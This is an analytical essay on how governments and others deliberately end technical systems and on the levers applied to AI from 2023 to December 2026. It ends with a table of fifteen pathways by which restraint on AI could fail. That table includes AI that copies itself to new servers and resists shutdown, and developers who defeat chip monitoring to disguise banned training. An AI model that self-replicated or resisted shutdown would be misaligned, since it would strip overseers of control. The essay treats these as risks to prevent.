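Governments now try to cause the decline of some technical systems, mostly to meet climate targets. In *Decline by design*, Trencher, Duygan and colleagues (2025) read the climate reports that ten high-emitting industrial countries submitted to the United Nations in December 2022. They found 233 policies that should reduce the use or production of something that causes emissions. About 53 percent were direct, such as a ban on coal power, and the rest were indirect, requiring or subsidising a replacement. About 69 percent of the direct policies used regulation, compared with 36 percent of the indirect ones.

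Trencher and his co-authors scored the design of each policy from 0 to 1. They asked whether it was legally binding, had a numerical target, acted quickly, applied nationwide, covered most of the system and aimed for a deep cut. For technologies, they also asked whether it reached existing equipment as well as new. The score is the average of the answers. The American lead limit of 1985 would score 5.5 / 6, or 0.92. It would earn full marks on five of the six questions that apply to a fuel, and half a mark for depth because it cut the lead in each gallon by 91 percent rather than 100.

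Policies that scored above 0.5 were projected to cut their sector's emissions by an average of 3.8 percent, against 1.1 percent for the others. Once the score was taken into account, it made no clear difference whether a policy was direct or indirect. The evidence is thin. Only 95 policies had usable projections, and governments made these themselves before any results were known. A deeper planned cut also raises a policy's score, so higher scores would go with larger projections even if every policy later failed.

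### Six forces

The four processes describe how a decline looks from inside an industry. To compare the historical cases, it is more useful to ask what pushed each system, and six forces cover most of the answers:

- A better rival offers users the same service more cheaply or conveniently.
- Failing finances leave owners unable to cover costs or borrow, for reasons other than a rival, such as a fixed fare.
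- An accident or scandal turns the public or officials against the system.
- A court or statute decides the future of the whole system or of the company that runs it.
- A rule on one component restricts a single part and leaves the rest alone.
- Defection means that a large user, supplier or owner leaves the system or changes sides.

In the table, a force is rated decisive if the outcome would probably have come at least a decade later without it, or never. It is rated contributing if it sped up or shaped the outcome, and absent if there is no good evidence that it did either. These ratings are judgements, and some could reasonably be different.

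| System | Better rival | Failing finances | Accident or scandal | Court or statute | Rule on one component | Defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American canals | Decisive | Contributing | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Telegrams | Decisive | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Contributing |
| American streetcars | Decisive | Decisive | Absent | Contributing | Absent | Contributing |
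| American reactor orders | Contributing | Decisive | Contributing | Contributing | Absent | Absent |
| German nuclear power | Absent | Absent | Decisive | Decisive | Absent | Absent |
| Bell System | Contributing | Absent | Contributing | Decisive | Contributing | Contributing |
| Electricity monopolies | Contributing | Contributing | Absent | Decisive | Absent | Decisive |
| American leaded gasoline | Absent | Absent | Absent | Contributing | Decisive | Contributing |

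In the table, defection is absent for reactors because utilities' refusal to order them was the outcome, so it cannot also be a cause. The scandal listed for Bell is the 1956 settlement. Defection is decisive for electricity because pressure from large industrial customers did much to get the laws passed. Leaded gasoline had no better rival, since unleaded fuel cost more and replaced it only because new cars needed it.

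### What the matrix shows

No single force appears in all eight cases. A better rival appears in six, and a court or statute also appears in six. The two cases without a better rival are German nuclear power and leaded gasoline, the two that governments phased out. A government can therefore remove a technology that is still cheaper than its substitutes, as long as the substitutes are good enough. The closest thing to a common condition is that most users in all eight cases could still travel, send messages, or buy electricity and fuel afterwards.

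No force clearly worked alone. The telephone came closest, because little else contributed to the telegram's end except businesses installing their own teletype machines. The telegram's end was also the slowest of the eight. Among governments, the Paris council came closest to acting alone when it phased out trams, but motorists already disliked them.

No accident in these cases ended a system's momentum by itself. Fukushima revived a phase-out that German opponents of nuclear power had already put into law once, while American reactors kept running after the accident.

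Only two of the six forces, a court or statute and a rule on one component, are always deliberate. Governments can also use some of the others, though less directly. They can build up a rival, as nearly half of the policies in the Paris Agreement study try to do, or provoke a defection, as American exhaust limits did when they turned General Motors against lead. Kivimaa and Kern (2015) argue that policy should combine support for new technologies with pressure on old ones, a combination that describes the removal of lead fairly well.

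Financial failure is harder to judge as a tactic because nobody in these cases used it on purpose. American cities helped ruin many streetcar companies while trying to protect riders. Campaigners who ask investors to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies are deliberately attempting something similar. Rosenbloom and Rinscheid list this tactic, divestment, as one of the main routes to deliberate decline. Opponents can't decently cause an accident, but they can have a law ready for when one happens.

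### How long the endings took

How long a system took to end depends heavily on when the count begins. The table therefore gives two starting points for each system, an early challenge and a later one that people at the time could hardly have missed.

| System | Early start | Later start | Outcome | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American canals | 1836, railway opens beside the Erie Canal | 1861, network stops growing | About 1900, over half closed | 64 or 39 |
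| Telegrams | 1876, telephone patent | 1945, traffic peaks | 2006, service ends | 130 or 61 |
| American streetcars | 1914, jitneys appear | 1920, ridership peaks | Late 1960s, few lines left | About 53 or 47 |
| American reactor orders | 1971, Calvert Cliffs ruling | 1973, fuel shock | 1979, no new orders | 8 or 6 |
| German nuclear power | 1970s, protests spread | 2002, first phase-out law | 2023, last closures | About 50 or 21 |
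| Bell System | 1949, first breakup suit | 1974, second suit | 1984, company divided | 35 or 10 |
| Electricity in California | 1978, independent producers gain access | 1992, transmission lines open | 1998, market opens | 20 or 6 |
| American leaded gasoline | 1924, refinery deaths | 1970, Clean Air Act | 1996, ban for cars | 72 or 26 |

The median time to an ending is a little over 50 years from the early dates and about 24 from the later ones. Whichever dates are used, the three quickest endings, for reactor orders, Bell and electricity, left the equipment in place and changed only who owned it, who could use it or whether anyone ordered more. The five that removed equipment or an ingredient, or ended a service, took at least 50 years from the early dates and at least 21 from the later ones. With eight cases this could be chance, but it makes sense, because a judge can divide a company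 on a set date while tracks and cars wear out slowly.

### Cases chosen because they ended

All eight systems in the matrix lost momentum or were dismantled, so the matrix can't show how often a given force succeeds. If 40 companies faced breakup suits and courts divided four of them, a historian who studied only those four would find a suit behind every breakup and might conclude that suits are powerful, although 36 companies stayed intact. To learn how often a force succeeds, a researcher also has to count the systems that withstood it.

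The research on decline has the same weakness. Bento and his co-authors looked only at places where decline was already visible, so they left out countries such as China, where nuclear power is growing. In *Thinking about industry decline*, Lamberg, Ojala and Peltoniemi reviewed historical studies of declining industries and found four kinds of explanation: politics, markets, technology and management. Their related paper, *Industry Decline as Historical and Theoretical Construct*, observes that such studies tend to tell a neat story from prosperity to collapse, in which managers and officials make things worse through poor choices. Managers in surviving industries probably made poor choices too, but fewer people write about those choices.

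Breakup suits are the easiest force to check because the failed ones are well documented. Of the six prominent American suits since 1969, only the one against Bell had led to a breakup by December 2026. IBM faced two of the six forces, a lawsuit and a strong rival in smaller computers, but kept its hold on mainframes. Unlike the streetcar companies, it had plenty of money.

The other forces did not always end momentum either. Trucks took most of the French railways' share of freight, but rail freight continued. Pacific Gas and Electric went bankrupt in 2001, but its customers kept using the same wires. Toronto's streetcars faced the same competition from cars as Detroit's but survived.

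The combustion car is the hardest case to explain, because nearly all of these forces have acted on it, yet about four in five new cars sold worldwide in 2023 still had a combustion engine. It has faced oil shocks, exhaust rules, growing competition from electric cars and the 2015 scandal over software that cheated emissions tests, and many carmakers have announced plans to phase it out.

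## Levers used on AI, 2023 to December 2026

Investors, local residents, governments and AI companies' own staff have put pressure on AI since 2023. They have stopped particular buildings, products and chip sales. None of them had visibly slowed AI's overall growth by early December 2026, when spending and construction were still at or near record levels.

### Investors and the autumn sell-off

Five American companies expected to spend up to $828 billion in 2026 on data centers, chips and other equipment (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Amazon planned to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, up to $88 billion. In the third quarter, all except Microsoft spent more on these investments than their operations brought in.

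They therefore need more outside money than they used to. Amazon sold $54 billion of bonds in March, and Alphabet said in June that it was raising $80 billion by selling shares (Veiga, 2026, *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits*). This gives investors some power over the pace of building, because they can refuse to lend or demand a higher return.

Share prices fell sharply in the autumn. On 30 October the Nasdaq Composite, an index weighted towards technology companies, lost 2.9 percent after a week of company results. On 5 November, two days after midterm elections in which voters backed limits on data centers, the Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent and the broader S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported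 in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). After another fall on 4 December the Nasdaq stood at 24,187, slightly below its close on 5 November.

Spending plans barely changed. In June, when investors were already nervous, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend up to $720 billion in 2026. By the end of October, the figure was $740 billion. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all signalled that week that they would keep spending (Kitson, 2026, *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*).

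Microsoft is the only one of the four that lowered its capital spending forecast, and investors had little influence on the decision. In July it cut the forecast from $190 billion to $175 billion because it changed how it accounts for buildings (Li 2026, *Microsoft does not raise its 2026 capital spending guidance*). Its shares rose by as much as 10 percent in after-hours trading, since most rivals were raising their forecasts. In October Microsoft cut another $5 billion because some contracts for computing power had slipped into the first half of 2027, according to the Chinese finance site JRJ (2026, *Some GPU contracts delayed*). The company expected to spend faster once that capacity arrived.

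All these forecasts came before the fall of 5 November, so they can't show how the companies responded to it. Their next quarterly results, due early in 2027, will be a better test. Dan Ives, an analyst usually optimistic about technology shares, told clients on the day of the fall that growth in spending would peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029. He still expected the total to pass $1 trillion in 2027 (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*).

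### Opposition to data centers

A large AI data center needs land, water, permits and a connection to the power grid, and local or state officials control most of these. Residents object to the noise, the demand for water and electricity, and the tax breaks. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports 843 opposition groups across every state but Hawaii.

Most of the figures come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. In its report *Q1 2026*, it counted at least 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion that local opposition had blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026, about as much as in all of 2025. In the second quarter the count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, still more than half of the large projects the group began tracking in that period.

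These totals overstate what opponents have permanently stopped, because they add delayed projects to blocked ones and count a project that opens six months late at its full value. Data Center Watch also sells reports on the political risk of building data centers, so it has a commercial reason to make the risk look large.

During the year, states moved from acting on individual projects to general moratoria. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria in the first quarter. The results so far are modest.

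| State | What happened | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | Governor Janet Mills vetoed a moratorium because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill | The governor-elect, Hannah Pingree, wants a pause |
| New York | Governor Kathy Hochul paused state permits for new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, in July | The pause can last up to one year |
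| Texas | Governor Greg Abbott stopped environmental permits for data center projects in September | The state has resumed permits, but the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium |
| Georgia | No statewide pause yet | The governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, wants one |

New York's data center moratorium was the first to cover a whole state. It halted $10 billion of development, according to the headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). But the biggest data centers were mostly going elsewhere anyway, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026).

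Texas matters much more, since a quarter of the planned American construction for AI is there, according to *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). Governor Greg Abbott had signed a 20-year tax exemption for large data centers in 2015 and turned against the industry only in the summer of 2026, when rural communities began to object. In August he halted approvals to power up large new sites, and on 21 September he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits. His election opponent, Gina Hinojosa, predicted that he would lift the pause right after the election. The agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, about eight weeks after the permit pause began and less than two weeks after Abbott lost (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*).

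Voters went further than most legislators. On 3 November, there were 41 local ballot measures on data centers in 10 states, and the side that wanted restrictions won all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counts 13 states. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Granville, Urbana and several other Ohio communities banned data centers outright, while Conneaut and Defiance banned those using more than 25 megawatts. The only defeat for restrictions was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

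A developer blocked by a local ban can look for another town, but a state government can close off far more land. In *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, Thomas (2026) calculates that governors elected in November could hold up 41 percent of planned capacity. Thomas expects pauses in some of the largest markets but does not think the vote will end the boom. Ives guessed that at least 10 percent of the 800 to 1,000 planned AI data centers would disappear and up to 20 percent would face a much longer approval process.

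Spending on American data center buildings meanwhile reached a record pace of $85 billion a year, up 73 percent in 12 months, according to Downing (2026), in *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*. These Census figures exclude servers, which usually cost more than the building. Only 1.4 percent of capacity in the main markets was vacant in the first half of 2026, as Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports from the property firm's data. Developers planned to start another $160 billion of projects in the fourth quarter, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Drive Billions in U.S. Q4 Kickoffs*, though planned starts often slip.

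Construction figures lag behind the politics because crews working in the summer of 2026 were mostly building projects that officials had approved earlier. Projects blocked in 2026 would affect the figures in 2027 or 2028. Companies may also build elsewhere. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said the day after the election that every large cloud company was now asking whether it needed to build outside the United States. If they do, American opponents will have moved some of the system abroad and perhaps raised its costs without stopping it.

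### Export controls on chips

AI chip production is concentrated in fewer companies than that of almost any other product of comparable value. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes those machines. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply nearly all the fast memory placed beside the processor. A government that can direct any one of these companies can cut off a buyer, and the United States has influence over all of them because they depend on American customers, software or parts.

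In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded two limits, one on computing speed and one on how fast chips exchange data with each other. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the computing speed but exchanged data slowly enough to avoid the restriction. A year later the department restricted those chips too. Nvidia then designed the H20, a much slower processor that was still useful for running trained models.

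The policy has since changed several times. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025, which cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in unsold stock and related charges that quarter. It allowed sales again that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue. By then, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could also sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent. The administration had earlier dropped a Biden rule that would have limited how many chips most other countries could buy.

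The controls made computing scarcer in China. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of them, told Congress in June 2025 that the Chinese company Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, a small number compared with Nvidia's output. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that a shortage of advanced chips, not of money, was holding it back. But DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which came close to the best American models of the time, on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule. A 2025 study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers also brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand banned chips in 2024.

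Chinese developers remained some months behind the leading American ones in late 2026, though nobody can say how much of the gap is due to the export controls. The controls did little to reduce the world's total use of AI chips, because TSMC could sell nearly all it made and chips that did not go to China went to other buyers. American officials intended the controls to keep the United States ahead, not to slow AI in general.

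### Laws and lawsuits

No American federal law limits how powerful an AI model a company may build. By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would require:

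- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Developers would be liable for harm that their models' unintended actions did to outsiders. It is also the only one that would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

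The Congress elected in 2024 ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but Trump can veto what they pass. States have acted sooner. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but these requirements do not limit what developers can build.

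The European Union has the broadest law, the AI Act, and has applied it in stages. Its bans on a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, took effect in February 2025. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, had to start documenting them in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The largest section, on high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing, was due to take effect in August 2026. The Commission proposed postponing it in November 2025, after companies complained that the technical standards were not ready. In spring 2026 the European Parliament and national governments backed new dates of December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

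On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority used an older European privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. Service returned about four weeks later, after the company added privacy notices and an age check. The order changed the product but did not affect the development of the underlying model.

American states have used consumer law against OpenAI. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users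 and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits.

These cases were only weeks or months old in early December. A loss could be expensive for OpenAI and force it to change how ChatGPT treats children. But courts normally order the maker of an unsafe product to fix it or pay damages, and neither would stop a company from training a larger model. Judges have been similarly cautious with Google, which can no longer make exclusive distribution deals for its AI app but keeps the app.

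### Calls to slow down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It also called for governments to impose a pause if developers would not stop. More than 30,000 people signed, among them Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. No major developer announced a pause, and Musk founded xAI that year. The letter helped bring the risks of AI into ordinary politics, though the success of ChatGPT would probably have done that anyway.

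In October 2025 the same institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses people until the public supports developing it and scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed it.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were worried about AI systems that do much of the work of building their successors. They asked for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate halt, so continued development does not mean the letter failed.

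Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk supported him. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed requiring large developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. Under the plan, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

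The effect of that wait would depend on how long each generation takes. If a company produced a much stronger model every six months, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle by half at most, and by less if the company used the time for testing it would have done anyway. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors.

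Companies have loosened their own promises. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its rivals did. The company dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *Time* that such promises no longer made sense while competitors raced ahead. In November, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, cited the change in a campaign statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

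A joint slowdown would answer Kaplan's objection, but competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit production. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The claim looks weak if the companies only made speeches and did not slow down, but it could still deter them from working out the details of a slowdown together. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one.

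### Systems that were withdrawn

Organisations have often stopped using particular AI systems. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), the best-known count, found 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had used or planned to use and then paused or cancelled. They included systems for detecting welfare fraud, predicting crime and flagging children at risk.

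Most of the systems ended for several reasons. In about half of the cases, the agency had come to doubt that the system worked. The other common causes were protests by civil society groups, critical news coverage and lawsuits. The study drew its cases partly from news reports and public records, so it probably missed systems that agencies dropped quietly, which would make protest and publicity look more important than they are. It also doesn't count the systems that agencies kept, so it can't give a cancellation rate.

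Two court cases show how much timing can matter. In February 2020 a Dutch court ended SyRI, which combined government records to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud, because it violated the right to private life. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income, which produced many debts that did not exist. Its legal basis collapsed in November 2019, more than three years after it began. By then the government had unlawfully collected A$751 million from about 381,000 people.

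A later study, *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024), examined how such endings come about in 40 cases where an organisation gave up a system because of actual or possible harm. It describes six phases, which can repeat: someone discovers the system, works out what is wrong with it, spreads the word and argues with the owner, who then makes a decision and shuts the system down. The scheme is a useful description, but every case ended in abandonment, so it cannot show which campaigns fail or why. The historical research on decline has the same weakness.

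A company can retire its own system much faster. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users were attached to the older model's warm manner and protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. In late January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. This time it kept to the date despite petitions, and most users moved to the model's successor. OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It had reported 800 million weekly users a few months earlier, so that could still be several hundred thousand people. Several private lawsuits had blamed GPT-4o for encouraging users' delusions or suicides, so attachment to the model was also a reason to remove it.

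Schools have tried to limit students' use of AI without any change to the products. In September 2026, New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest American school districts, announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York's covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students (Education Week, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, 2026). The districts can control lessons and school computers, but students can still use the same chatbots on their phones at home.

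## Whether the historical levers would work on AI

Each of the six forces that ended older systems worked only under certain conditions. Governments could ban leaded gasoline because refiners had other ways to raise octane, and a court could divide Bell because the whole company operated under American law. The table compares these conditions with the state of AI in early December 2026.

| Force | What it needed in the past | Whether AI meets the condition |
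|---|---|---|
| Better rival | Another technology that served the same need | No: users who leave one AI model mostly move to another |
| Failing finances | Owners who could not cover their costs or borrow | Partly: builders need outside money, but the largest have other profitable businesses |
| Accident or scandal | Organised opponents with a law ready | Partly: Congress has three proposals and has passed none |
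| Court or statute | A government with authority over the system | Partly: a government can control companies and sales at home, but not AI worldwide |
| Rule on one component | A part that everyone needs and few companies make | Yes, for advanced chips |
| Defection | A large participant that gains by changing sides | No: executives have called for a slowdown, but no major developer has stopped |

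A financial collapse would probably affect AI much as it affected American nuclear power. Companies would stop ordering data centers and training larger models, but they would keep running their existing ones as long as customers' fees covered electricity and staff. AI would stagnate, but a later recovery could restart its growth.

### No rival technology

Railways took freight from the canals, but nothing comparable is drawing people away from AI. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, most users moved to its successor. AI is the newer technology, and it is taking over work from search engines, ordinary software and people.

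A government ending a use of AI would therefore have to remove something its users still preferred, as governments did with lead and German reactors. Many individual uses of AI also have adequate substitutes. A welfare agency that cancels an automated fraud check can go back to caseworkers, but a company that has reorganised its programming around AI would lose much more by giving it up.

### Models that anyone can copy

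A government that closes a reactor knows where the reactor is, but it may not know where every copy of an AI model is. A model is a file of learned numbers, called weights, and some companies publish theirs for anyone to download. The largest of these open models take up about one terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which takes a little over two hours to copy on a connection of one gigabit per second.

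Some American companies already use AI models whose weights Washington cannot recall. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that start-ups and large firms were adopting Chinese open models because they were cheap, easy to customise and worked well. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted to keep them out of federal contracts and build up American open models, which Washington could not recall either.

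AI models can be copied, so removing one completely is almost impossible, but phase-outs seldom remove a technology completely. Leaded fuel, for example, is still used in small planes. A government could forbid cloud companies and employers to offer a model, and most people would then stop using it, even if enthusiasts kept copies. Serving millions of users also takes far more chips than running one copy. A published model does not improve unless someone spends money on it, so copying protects AI better against dismantling than against stagnation. Incomplete removal would not be enough for a model so dangerous that a few copies could do great harm.

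### Rival governments

The Defense Department defended the Bell monopoly on national security grounds and eventually lost, but no foreign telephone company stood to gain from the breakup. A country that slows its own AI companies may give foreign rivals the lead.

Britain tried to keep its technological lead during the Industrial Revolution by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export machinery. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament gave up the policy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use this case in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* to argue that governments struggle to contain technologies with very large economic benefits. They expect regulation of AI to resemble nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect, more than the regulation of nuclear power. The British case is weaker evidence about advanced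 chips, because a smuggled chip-printing machine is far harder to copy than a spinning machine was.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for guidance on AI. Several study the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, by one account because it would have locked in the American lead. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded later, once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

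AI and nuclear technology differ greatly. Uranium's radioactivity helps inspectors find it, but chips are not radioactive. Nuclear technology has no close equivalent to model weights that anyone can copy. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear research, and no event has united opinion about AI as the bombing of Hiroshima did about nuclear weapons. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, identifies failed policies to avoid and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. That is reasonable, but all 43 works in the review make the nuclear comparison, so the review cannot show whether comparing AI with another technology would be more useful.

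Governments also have to convince one another that they are holding back. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a hard case, in which the United States seems about to build AI powerful enough to overwhelm other countries. A frightened rival might attack first, so the United States would want to make a credible promise not to threaten the rival's survival. Restraint here means not using the advantage, so development could continue.

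To make that promise believable, a government has to face a penalty that it pays only if it breaks its word. An expensive gesture would not work, because a government that planned to cheat would pay for it too. For example, the United States could deposit $500 billion with a third country and lose it if it broke the promise. But the deposit would not be enough if domination seemed worth $5 trillion. Leaders may also change, or change their minds once they have the power.

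Patell and Guest suggest placing American chips in a country the United States does not control. American companies could use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. Patell and Guest think no single measure would be enough, but several together might reassure a rival already unsure whether AI could give anyone such dominance.

A pause in development would be easier to prove in one respect, because rivals would not have to guess how a country would behave once dominant. They would still have to be sure it had no secret data centers, which Patell and Guest also count among the hardest things to verify. Intrusive checks have some precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of each other's nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mistrust.

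### AI that helps to build AI

Unlike streetcars, AI now does part of the work of improving its own technology. The most detailed evidence comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and they tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

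The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

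Doubling the overall pace of progress takes much more than double the research work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). If half of normal progress comes from more chips and half from better algorithms, and the contribution from chips stays the same, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and experiments on chips. If the two matter equally and the number of chips available for experiments does not change, tripling the pace takes nine times as much work. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress takes four to nine times as much work at the start of an acceleration, and perhaps ten times by now, because each new idea is harder to find. Her figures depend on this simple model.

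Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). On 29 November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless called self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may use different definitions, since AI can help with every release without making the releases improve any faster. The pace of progress may also differ between Anthropic and DeepMind. Either way, METR's result for one company does not establish the pace of the industry.

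Slow levers would be less useful if AI progress sped up. Even the quickest historical endings took at least six years, and at double speed, six years would bring as much progress as 12 did before. Limits on human researchers would also achieve less if AI could do their work.

But the same model implies that chips become more important. If AI multiplies research work tenfold, the number of experiments a company can run becomes the main limit on its progress, and a government can reduce that number by restricting chips. AI is also much younger than the systems in the historical cases. ChatGPT was four years old in late 2026, and Hughes thought society had the most influence over a system before it gained momentum.

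### Fifteen ways to lose control

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that favours halting advanced AI development. *The Closing Window* examines what might leave governments unable to restrain AI if they later decided to. It aims to preserve the option of an international ban on training any model with more than a set amount of computing. Under this plan, governments would gather AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips and restrict some research, while people could keep using existing models that were safe enough.

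The table lists Barnett's 15 pathways, with a rating of how hard each would be to reverse.

| Development | How it would weaken restraint | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips become untraceable | Smugglers or governments hide enough for a large training run | Difficult |
| Chip production spreads | Inspectors have too many factories to watch | Difficult |
| Someone defeats chip monitoring | Developers disguise banned training as permitted work | Possible |
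| Distributed training improves | Developers combine small clusters that nobody monitors | Difficult |
| Algorithms improve | Training a dangerous model takes fewer chips | Almost impossible |
| New kinds of AI appear | A limit on training no longer limits what AI can do | Almost impossible |
| Research limits fail | Researchers move abroad or join secret programmes | Difficult |
| A company trains a dangerous model | Nobody can prove that it deleted every copy | Almost impossible |
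| Someone releases that model | Thousands of people can run it | Almost impossible |
| Someone releases AI that can run without people | It copies itself to new servers and resists shutdown | Almost impossible |
| Society comes to depend on AI | Voters and businesses resist the cost of restraint | Difficult |
| AI companies gain influence | They lobby against limits | Possible |
| Governments refuse inspections | Rivals cannot trust one another | Possible |
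| Enforcement is weak | Countries expect no punishment for cheating | Possible |
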